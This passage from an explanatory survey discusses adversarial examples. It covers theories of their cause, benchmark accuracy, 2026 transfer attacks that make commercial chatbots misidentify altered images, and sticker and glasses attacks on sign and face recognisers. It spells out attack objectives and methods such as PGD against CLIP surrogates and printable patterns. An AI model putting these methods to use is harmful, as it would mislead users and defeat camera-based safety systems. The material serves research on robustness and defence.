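Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the new network could do well only by learning from the small changes. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned the visible shape would call every dog in the test set a cat. The small changes must therefore contain information that also holds for ordinary images.

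In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with considerable accuracy on adversarial examples. The theory also explains why adversarial examples made for one network can mislead another, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also misled most often by adversarial examples made for ResNet-50.

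Two replies from 2019 qualify the result. Gabriel Goh showed that some visible information leaks into the set with random targets, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy of networks trained on it. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that fragile features are one sufficient cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not depend on fragile features and come from blind spots of one particular set of weights. The networks with random weights are also difficult to explain by fragile features, since they have learned no patterns from data and small changes still mislead them.

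Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small pieces of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than unfamiliar patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which fragile features count as useful only if a network can learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

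### When geometry makes errors unavoidable

A third group of explanations does not depend on how a network works. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, considers data spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose the radius is 1 and a recogniser is wrong on 1% of the surface. In three dimensions, the errors could form a cap around the north pole, 1.27 away from any point on the equator. In $n$ dimensions, a random point is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ above or below the equator, so almost the whole surface lies close to the equator. A cap covering 1% of the surface then begins at a height of about $2.33/\sqrt{n}$. With 150,528 dimensions, a point on the equator is only about 0.006 from the cap, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. By a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality, errors in any other arrangement lie at least as close to a typical point.

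Greater accuracy helps little. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the distance from 0.006 to about 0.012.

Other researchers proved similar results under different assumptions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, covers images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and class boundaries of any shape, provided that each class takes up enough of the space of possible images. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assume that a smooth function generates the images from a list of random numbers. They derive a limit on the robustness of any classifier and show that some misleading changes transfer between accurate classifiers.

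The calculation by Gilmer and colleagues applies only to a classifier that makes some errors. The results of Shafahi and Fawzi also apply to a classifier that makes none, because an image can be classified correctly and still lie close to the boundary of its class.

High dimension alone does not rule out a robust classifier. Gilmer and colleagues tested networks on distinguishing points on two spheres, one inside the other, which can be done perfectly by measuring each point's distance from the centre. Standard networks have difficulty with this task in high dimensions, but *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

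Natural images probably do not meet the theorems' assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that real images do not cover a sphere evenly and may lie near a surface of much lower dimension. It concludes that the geometric argument is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Human vision also gives reason to doubt the argument. A limit on every possible classifier would apply to people too, yet the changes that mislead networks generally do not affect them.

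In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated that the natural images of one class vary in only about 20 independent ways. On a sphere with 20 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface is about half a radius from a typical point, so a small set of misclassified images would no longer have to be close to a typical image.

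Low-dimensional data bring a different problem. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a network can classify the surface where the data lie correctly and still be wrong just off it, in any of the many directions where it has no training examples. Salvatore and colleagues looked for such errors by starting from random noise and adjusting the image until a network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. They repeated this to see how widely the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, and almost all looked like noise to a person. If the region of images that a network confidently assigns to a class extends in so many dimensions, it should pass close to nearly every image. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller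 regions, though even the best network's images varied in about 250 dimensions.

The correlation is suggestive, but the method may exaggerate it. Each search starts from random noise, so if the searches stop close to where they started, their end points will vary because the noise does. Robust networks are also less confident, typically 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 images that they classify correctly, so a fixed threshold of 90% may by itself make their regions smaller.

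### Too little data or too few weights

Robustness may instead be possible but require more training data. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple task in which each class is a cloud of points around a centre. They proved that one example can be enough for good clean accuracy, while good robust accuracy can require a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the input size, which is about 388 for an input of 150,528 values. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reach a related conclusion for data on a low-dimensional surface, and prove that training on small balls around the examples uses data inefficiently.

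In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a similar argument about network size. A network needs roughly as many weights as training examples to fit noisy labels exactly. It needs roughly the number of examples times the number of dimensions to fit them with a smooth function, meaning one whose output cannot jump after a small change of input. For the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, this is about 200 billion weights if every pixel value counts as a dimension, far more than ordinary image networks have. If only 20 dimensions count, it is about 26 million, close to the size of ResNet-50. The theorem's practical meaning therefore depends heavily on how many dimensions count, which nobody knows precisely. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so a network with enough weights may still learn a function that is not smooth.

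### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns a network's internal representation. A layer with 512 units has 512 independent directions, but the network may need to represent thousands of features. It can do so by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, the network reads feature $j$ as

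$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

Interference is the total that other features add to a target feature's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5. The linear account uses the same sum, with pixels instead of features.

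Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features were, the more of them the network packed in and the more vulnerable it became to small input changes. Adversarial training reduced this packing, which is called superposition. Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so their evidence from ResNet-18 is indirect. Using a tool that estimates which features are active, they found about 351 in the last stage for images attacked with PGD, against 126 for clean ones.

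*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) makes sharper predictions, using an artificial task in which the overlaps between features determine the best attack exactly. The changes found by PGD pointed in almost the same direction as this best attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When every class had its own direction, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attack transfer between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features.

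The evidence from real images was weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues forced the ten classes of CIFAR-10 through two dimensions in vision transformers, the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

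Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple causal link. On easy tasks with large networks, adversarial training increased both robustness and the number of features per unit. It reduced the number of features per unit only when the task was hard or the network was small. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects these reductions to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. On this account, adversarial training discards fragile features, so fewer remain to share the space. The discarded features overlapped more with other features than the ones the network kept.

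### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

If fragile patterns help a network to classify clean images, giving them up should lower its clean accuracy. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues built a task where this must happen. One input value matches the label 95% of the time, and no small change can reverse it. For illustration, suppose another 10,000 values each lean towards the label by only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average is right about 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each value by 0.06 away from the label makes the average wrong just as often. A recogniser that uses only the first value scores 95% with or without an attack. In this task, no recogniser with 99% clean accuracy can have more than 19% robust accuracy.

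Natural images may not resemble this task. Ilyas and colleagues describe a very similar task where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between CIFAR-10 images with different labels. Even the closest pair differed by about 0.2 in some pixel value, more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. So there is a function that labels all those images correctly and gives the same label after any change within the budget, but a network may not be able to learn it from the available data and apply it to new images.

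Robust training does not always reduce clean accuracy. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues lowered the clean error from 0.94% to 0.84% by training on sign-method examples, but the task was easy and the attack weak, so the result does not show that accuracy would hold up in harder cases. Gorton and Lewis suggest a more basic reason to expect some loss of accuracy. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, a robust network must give up some of the extra features that superposition lets it represent. On present evidence, the trade-off is common with current training methods, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for natural images.

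### What higher test scores would change

None of these accounts implies that a better score on unaltered images will remove the problem. On the linear account, a test score does not measure how steeply the output changes between the test images. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network may even raise its score by learning more fragile patterns. In the sphere calculation, each large reduction in error brings only a small improvement in resistance to small changes. Where the assumptions of Shafahi and colleagues or Fawzi and colleagues hold, even a network with a perfect score could still be misled by small changes to images.

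The theories about data and size give more reason for hope, because robustness may require the same larger datasets and networks that produced many of the better scores. Superposition gives a mixed prediction, since a wider network has more room for each feature but may use that room for more features. CLIP still had the problem, although OpenAI trained it on a very large collection of images and captions. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a caption of random letters gave nearly the same result.

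## Image recognition: accuracy and attacks through image files

In the standard ImageNet test, a recogniser assigns each of 50,000 photographs to one of 1,000 classes. The convolutional network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in 2012 got about 59% right. The best networks of 2025, most of them vision transformers, get between 88% and 90%. Developers also build such networks into chatbots that answer questions about pictures, so attackers have more to gain from misleading the networks.

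### From pixels to a label

If every unit in the first layer had a separate weight for each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image, the layer would be enormous. A convolutional layer uses small filters instead. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and a constant, and the network applies those same weights at every position $(u,v)$ in the image:

$$y_{u,v} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_{c,i,j}\,x_{c,\,u+i,\,v+j}\Big),$$

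where $c$ runs over the colours and $i,j$ over the positions inside the filter. Suppose one row of a filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1. Over neighbouring pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 it gives 0.6, and over three equal pixels it gives 0. Such a filter responds to places where the image gets brighter from left to right, wherever they are.

Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, and the next layer's filters run over all these grids together. Every few layers the network shrinks the grids, so a unit deeper in the network depends on a larger area of the photograph. Early filters usually respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures and to parts such as eyes or wheels. At the end, the network typically averages each grid over all positions, computes one score per class from the averages, and applies softmax to the scores.

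A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide. A 224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network turns each patch into a vector and supplies information about its position. In every layer it then computes three more vectors for each patch $i$, called the query $q_i$, the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$, and mixes the patches as follows:

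$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The weight $a_{ij}$ is the share that patch $j$ contributes to the new vector for patch $i$. A patch showing an ear can draw on a patch showing a tail in the first layer, even if they lie in opposite corners, while a convolutional network with small filters needs many layers to connect them. Many vision transformers carry one extra vector, the *class token*, which gathers information from the whole image, and compute the class scores from it.

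An attacker can compute slopes for the pixels through either design, so PGD works on both.

### Features learned without labels

For most of the time since 2012, the most accurate image networks learned from labels or captions that people wrote. The network in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) learned its features from images alone and came within about a point of those networks in accuracy. In this kind of training, called *self-supervised*, the network learns from a task whose answers come from the images themselves, so it needs no human labels.

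DINOv3's main task uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. Training cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each image, and adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another. If the student sees only a dog's leg and the teacher sees the whole dog, the student has to pick up whatever the two crops have in common. A second task hides some patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's vectors for them. Another loss term spreads apart the outputs for different images, because otherwise the two copies could agree perfectly by giving every image the same output.

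The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion weights. Siméoni and colleagues, most of them at Meta, started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts and selected 1.7 billion that covered visual concepts evenly. In shorter trial runs, training on the raw collection gave 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and training on the final mixture gave 87.2%. The team also drew a tenth of all training batches from ImageNet's own photographs, without labels, so DINOv3 had trained on photographs similar to those in the test.

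To measure accuracy, they froze all 6.7 billion weights of the network (the *backbone*) and trained a single layer on top (a *linear probe*) with ImageNet's labels. The probe has only about 4.1 million weights and computes the class scores as $Wh+b$, where $h$ is the class token, a list of 4,096 numbers. It reached 88.4% accuracy, which a layer this simple can do only if the backbone has already separated the classes.

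The same frozen backbone also did well at detection, which means drawing a box around each object and naming it, and at segmentation, which means assigning a category to every pixel. Scores for both tasks depend on intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. On the detection benchmark COCO, the system reached a mean average precision of 66.1, a measure that combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of objects found, over a range of required overlaps. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 66.0, but the competing systems retrained at least 300 million weights, while this one trained only 100 million. On ADE20k, a segmentation benchmark with 150 categories, the mean intersection over union was 63.0, equal to the best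 earlier result.

Long training caused a problem that the ImageNet score did not reveal. Classification kept improving, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 of the first million steps, as the vectors of unrelated patches grew more alike. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with a term they call Gram anchoring,

$$\big\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top}\big\rVert^2,$$

where each row of $X_S$ is the student's vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ holds the vectors from an earlier copy of the network. The products contain the similarity of every pair of patches, so the term restores the earlier pattern of similarities while leaving the vectors themselves free to change. Segmentation with a linear layer rose from 50.3 to 55.7, and ImageNet accuracy changed by only 0.2 points.

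Other groups already train smaller networks to reproduce DINOv3's features. *CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one that examines a scene through a series of low-resolution glimpses. Its initial training took 166 hours on one graphics processor, and after further training on the labels it reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

### Wrong labels and new photographs

Some of ImageNet's test labels are wrong, and others name only one of several objects in the picture. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues published a corrected set of labels, called ReaL. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a set of new photographs, called V2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. ObjectNet, also from 2019, shows everyday objects from odd angles and in unexpected places. Siméoni and colleagues report accuracy on all of them.

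| Network | Original test | ReaL | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (2023) | 87.3% | 89.9% | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 90.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| Perception Encoder, trained with captions | 89.3% | 90.4% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| ViT-22B, trained with labels | 89.5% | 90.9% | 83.2% | 74.3% |

The figures for ViT-22B come from a slightly different procedure. DINOv3's error falls from 11.6% to 9.6% with corrected labels, so roughly a sixth of its apparent error came from incorrect labels. Its error on the new photographs is 18.6%, 60% higher than on the original ones. Recht and colleagues attributed such drops in accuracy mainly to the new pictures being slightly harder, not to years of tuning on one test set.

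These corrections are larger than the differences between the leading networks. Perception Encoder is 0.9 points ahead of DINOv3 on the original test, but only 0.2 ahead on V2, and the two tie on ReaL. ViT-22B leads on three of the tests but trails both other networks on ObjectNet.

The original test also no longer separates strong networks from weak ones well. The smallest DINOv3 transformer, with 21 million weights, scores 87.0% on ReaL, which is 3.4 points below the full model, but on ObjectNet the gap is 28 points. Changing the image resolution can also lower accuracy. When images were given at 512 pixels instead of 256, a small convolutional network trained with labels dropped from 87.3% to 83.0% on ReaL and from 44.5% to 27.1% on ObjectNet.

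Ranking first on average across many tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared up to 20 leading models in pairs on each of ten public leaderboards from vision, language, audio and other fields. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average won on more than 60% of the tasks, whether its lead was more than a small fraction of the variation between tasks, and whether it would keep that lead if a fifth of the datasets were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one of these fairly lenient checks.

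None of these tests involves an attacker. DINOv3 had the lowest error in its comparison on images with blur, noise and other common damage, but the noise experiments of Szegedy and colleagues showed that tolerating such damage gives little protection against changes computed to cause errors.

### Image encoders inside chatbots

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Its visual part is usually a vision transformer without the final classification layer, called an *image encoder*, which outputs vectors instead of a label. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an open example, PaliGemma 2. An encoder called SigLIP processes the image, a further step converts its vectors to the format that the language model uses for words, and the model receives the converted vectors and the user's question as one sequence. In symbols,

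$$\text{answer} = L\big(P(e(x)),\,q\big),$$

where $x$ is the image, $e$ the encoder, $P$ the conversion, $q$ the question and $L$ the language model. In this design the language model has no access to the pixels. All it can use about the picture has passed through $e$.

Many of these encoders derive from CLIP, which trains two networks, one for images and one for captions, on pairs of images and captions. Training raises the similarity between an image's vector and its own caption's vector, and lowers the similarity to other captions. Similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An image and a phrase can therefore be near each other in the same vector space, and an attacker can alter a picture to move its vector towards that of either another picture or a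 phrase.

According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder, which anyone can download. An attacker who targets LLaVA can therefore work with the exact encoder it uses. BLIP-2 uses a related encoder, EVA-CLIP, while InternVL3, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL use differently designed encoders. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI do not publish their encoders, so attacks on their products depend on transfer, in which an image made to fool one model also fools another.

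People and programs act on these models' answers. Users of the social network X ask xAI's chatbot Grok whether a posted picture is genuine. Shoppers ask models to compare two products, and browser agents choose from a page of search results. Platforms use such models to decide which images to allow, and developers connect them to camera feeds and to software that operates a desktop computer. A wrong answer in these settings can lead to a purchase or a public accusation, while a wrong label in the older experiments usually had no further effect.

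### The 2026 attacks on commercial models

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and two colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether old techniques could be used for "authority laundering", in which a falsehood chosen by an attacker reaches the user as the sincere judgement of a trusted system. They attacked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Llama 4 Maverick and versions of Gemini 3.

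Each attack starts with a *source* image, which people will see, and a *target*, which the model should respond to instead. The target can be another image or a phrase. The researchers used several public CLIP encoders $e_1,\dots,e_k$ as surrogates and looked for the altered image that comes closest to the target in all of them:

$$\max_{x}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(e_i(x),\,e_i(\text{target})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-\text{source}\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

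The researchers solved this with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD), using 15,000 steps and applying random image transformations to improve transfer to other models. They normally limited the change to each pixel to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. They did not know the commercial models' weights or designs and did not use the models' outputs to adjust the images.

Planning the attack takes more ingenuity than computing it. Zhang and colleagues first imagine an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives, and ask which honest answer would serve that attacker. Even with this control, the attacker cannot make a model with access to current news answer "Elon Musk" when someone asks who died today. But the attacker can take an image of a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, alter it so that the model perceives a photograph of Musk, and ask "who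 is it?" The model then correctly names the man it perceives, and readers who see the headline wrongly conclude that Musk has died.

The first systematic test used eight photographs of well-documented events, among them the Apollo 11 landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The researchers steered each photograph towards the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the photograph was authentic, giving 40 answers per model. The second test used photographs of ten celebrities. The researchers steered each one towards each of the other nine celebrities, then showed the resulting 90 images to four models and asked who the person was.

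| Model | Called the historical photograph fake | Named the attacker's chosen celebrity | Failed to name the right celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | refuses | refuses |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
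| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses | refuses |

The middle column is the most convincing, because the last one may include people the model would not have recognised anyway. Grok named the chosen celebrity for 49 of the 90 images. Because there are only 90 images and they reuse ten faces, the differences between models are uncertain by ten percentage points or more.

The results for the historical photographs are harder to interpret because the pictures had in fact been altered. A model that detected the added noise could correctly call the image manipulated, and Zhang and colleagues found elsewhere that models can pick out the altered version of a picture when asked. Some of the answers may therefore mean that the file was altered, not that the event never happened. Testing this would require altering the same photographs to steer the model towards a neutral phrase, and the published rates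 include no such comparison. An ordinary user may not notice the difference, so the harm could be much the same.

Altered images got past content filters in 70% to 100% of attempts in tests. The abstract's range of 22% to 100% also includes results from the celebrity test. Neither the filter tests nor the celebrity test included Claude Opus 4.6.

Other results rest on one or a few images, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The researchers steered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, towards a prenatal supplement. Five models declared the product safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. Grok approved a death cap mushroom after the researchers steered its picture towards an edible species. When they steered a picture of a $50 watch towards a Rolex, every model recommended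 it over a $440 watch that all had preferred before. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, picked a toy watch made of candy from a screenshot of Amazon search results after they steered its picture towards an Apple Watch.

### Where the attacks failed

Printed words were the main obstacle to the attacks because the models read text well. For the drug packages, the researchers had to raise the limit on pixel changes to 32/255, about 13% of the brightness range. In screenshots of news articles, altering only the photograph failed against every model. Altering the entire screenshot, including the text, worked against some of them, but not when the question directed the model to the text. When asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline and gave the right name.

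The attack also mostly failed at smaller perturbation budgets. In the celebrity test, almost no image at 4/255 made a model name the chosen person, although one picture of a watch succeeded against most models. At 8/255, the noise is sometimes barely visible and sometimes obvious on close inspection. Long answers can also reveal the attack. In one case, Grok warned against a common painkiller and then discussed Roaccutane, which it had misidentified as the drug on the box, but a one-sentence answer contained no such clue.

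Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as a lower bound on what attackers can do, because they deliberately used a basic method and did nothing to hide the noise beyond keeping it within the budget. A real attacker could also test several versions in a private account and publish only one that worked. If each attempt succeeded independently 22% of the time, ten attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success. Attempts with similar images are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but several attempts would still be more likely to produce a success than one.

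The success rates are a lower bound for a patient attacker who can choose the images, but not necessarily for every image an attacker might care about. The researchers chose suitable sources and targets by hand for their case studies. Attacks are harder on text-heavy images and when the source and target are dissimilar. In the celebrity test, attacks succeeded more often when the source and target were people of the same sex, though the groups were very small.

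### Why refusal training does not help

Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests. This training changes how the language model $L$ responds to a given combination of picture and question. It does not change what the encoder makes of a picture, at least in the simple design described above. Suppose that an altered image $x+r$ gives exactly the same vectors as a harmless target $t$. Then

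$$L\big(P(e(x+r)),\,q\big)=L\big(P(e(t)),\,q\big)$$

for every question and every possible $L$. The model can refuse the altered image only if it also refuses the harmless one. Someone who asks about a prenatal supplement should get a helpful answer, and so the person with the altered picture of Roaccutane gets the same one.

In this attack, the model follows its rules but applies them to the wrong picture. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack even depends on the model's good conduct, since nobody would be misled by the verdict of a system they did not trust. A jailbreak, by contrast, gets a model to do something its training forbids, and a prompt injection inserts instructions from an outsider. Better training could in principle teach the model to resist both of these.

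In practice, $x+r$ never matches the target exactly, and the remaining traces explain why models can still read the text or detect the noise. A developer could train a model to use those traces, but this would be a defence against adversarial examples, with all the difficulties of such defences, and would not teach the model what to refuse.

Refusing to identify anyone offers some protection, because the refusal does not depend on who the model thinks the person is. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone in the celebrity photographs, so the attack could not make them give a wrong name. Both also declined to name the subject of an altered article about a drug arrest. But when the researchers altered an obituary of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models identified him as Elon Musk in every attempt, even though the article named Ahn.

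### How far the transfer reaches

Zhang and colleagues think their images transfer because the changes encode concepts that many models share, rather than quirks of one network. When they started from random noise and steered it towards the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", fragments of the words and a figure resembling Musk became visible. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer, though here a person can partly see the shared patterns.

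*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks shopping agents through altered images, suggests that similarity to CLIP also matters. In a test the paper calls preliminary, its attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. Against OpenAI's older GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 13% or 16% of the time with one surrogate and 41% with two, and further surrogates added little. Part of the effect therefore appears to be specific to CLIP and related encoders. A vendor with a very different encoder might be better off, although even 39% would be a serious failure rate for a program that spends money.

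Newer models are also vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) uses a different transfer attack from the earlier study and shows examples from the public chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the models that misidentified altered pictures, and in one example all three models tested mistook a panda for a dog. These are selected examples, so they do not give a success rate, and because the method differs, the paper does not replicate the earlier study. There is no known independent replication.

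Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. They had received no reply when the paper appeared.

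## Cameras in the physical world: road signs and faces

The attacks on chatbots altered image files. An attacker who wants to mislead a car or a door camera usually cannot reach the file and has to alter an object that the camera will photograph. The attacker cannot control the distance or the light, and the product may take dozens of pictures before it acts. Misleading the network in one picture is a *component-level* success, while changing what the car or the door does is a *system-level* success. Tests on commercially available cars show that component-level success often does not lead to system-level success.

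### What a printed pattern must survive

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), measured how much printing changes an attacker's pattern. When they could edit every pixel in a digital image of a face, an average change of 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255 fooled a face recogniser in every attempt. Printing a pattern and scanning it back in shifted its pixels by an average of 22.9, so a change as small as 1.7 has little chance of surviving printing.

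*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes further difficulties that road signs pose for an attacker. As a car approaches, the sign grows in the picture and its angle changes. Light and weather vary, and the sign or the camera may be dirty. The attacker can paint the sign but not the scenery behind it. The change also has to be strong enough for the camera's sensor to register, so people can generally see it too. Both teams gave up on invisible changes and looked for patterns that people would ignore, such as graffiti on a sign or a pair of glasses on a face.

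To cope with changing views, an attacker computes one pattern that works well on average over many of them, a technique called *expectation over transformation*. Eykholt and colleagues minimise

$$\lambda\lVert M r\rVert + \mathrm{NPS}(r) + \mathbb{E}_i\Big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M r)),\,t\big)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the pattern and $M$ is a mask that is 1 where the attacker may place a sticker and 0 elsewhere. Each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, and $T_i$ turns and stretches the pattern to fit the sign in that picture. The loss $J$ is low when the network $f$ gives the attacker's chosen label $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes. Some pictures were photographs from different distances and angles, and others were versions that the researchers had cropped, brightened or distorted by computer.

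Averaging over viewpoints favours patterns that work moderately well from every angle. Suppose one pattern gives the chosen label a probability of 90% from straight ahead but 5% from the side, while another gives it 45% from both. With the logarithmic loss used in training, the first has an average loss of 1.55 and the second 0.80, so the second is better by this measure. A probability of 45% can be enough to make the chosen label the network's top prediction if the rest is split among many labels.

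The term NPS, for "non-printability score", comes from Sharif and colleagues. For a single colour $\hat p$ it is

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|,$$

where $P$ is a set of colours that the printer can produce. The product is zero as soon as one printable colour matches exactly, and it stays small if one comes close. To find $P$, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the results to 30 colours. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because cameras capture these poorly. During the calculation they kept moving the glasses by up to three pixels and turning them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern would still work if the glasses slipped slightly.

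### Altered stop signs and patterned glasses

Eykholt and colleagues tested their method on two sign classifiers they had trained. The first recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. They photographed altered stop signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, then filmed them with a smartphone mounted on a car approaching at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. A few black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the first classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the frames from the moving car. A poster covering the whole sign succeeded every time in both tests. On the second classifier, trained on German signs and American stop signs, similar stickers succeeded from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the driving frames.

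In some of these cases, the speed limit was only slightly more probable than "stop". From one position, the probabilities were 37% and 31%. Another set of stickers, shaped like ordinary graffiti, worked from only 10 of the 15 positions, and the five where it failed were all within 10 feet of the sign.

The rates also depend on favourable conditions. The researchers had the weights of both classifiers and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With a roughly random crop, the stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although both still misread the sign in at least 90% of cases. A car needs a *detector*, which has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that these stickers did not work on the detectors of the time. Later that year,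 Eykholt and colleagues reported an improved version of the attack that worked on a detector.

An attacker could also alter the camera instead of the signs. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes a dotted sticker for this purpose. The attacker then doesn't have to alter every object the camera might see, but needs access to the camera.

Sharif and colleagues used patterned glasses for two kinds of attack: *dodging*, an untargeted attack that makes the network identify the wearer as anyone else, and *impersonation*, a targeted attack that makes it identify the wearer as a chosen person. They printed the frames on glossy paper for about 22 cents a pair and stuck them to real glasses. Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two networks, one that could recognize 10 people and one that could recognize 143.

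Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of pictures. The 80% rate was for the only one of the three people who normally wore glasses. The smaller network had apparently learned to associate glasses with him, and none of his pictures misled it until he wore larger frames that covered 10% of the image.

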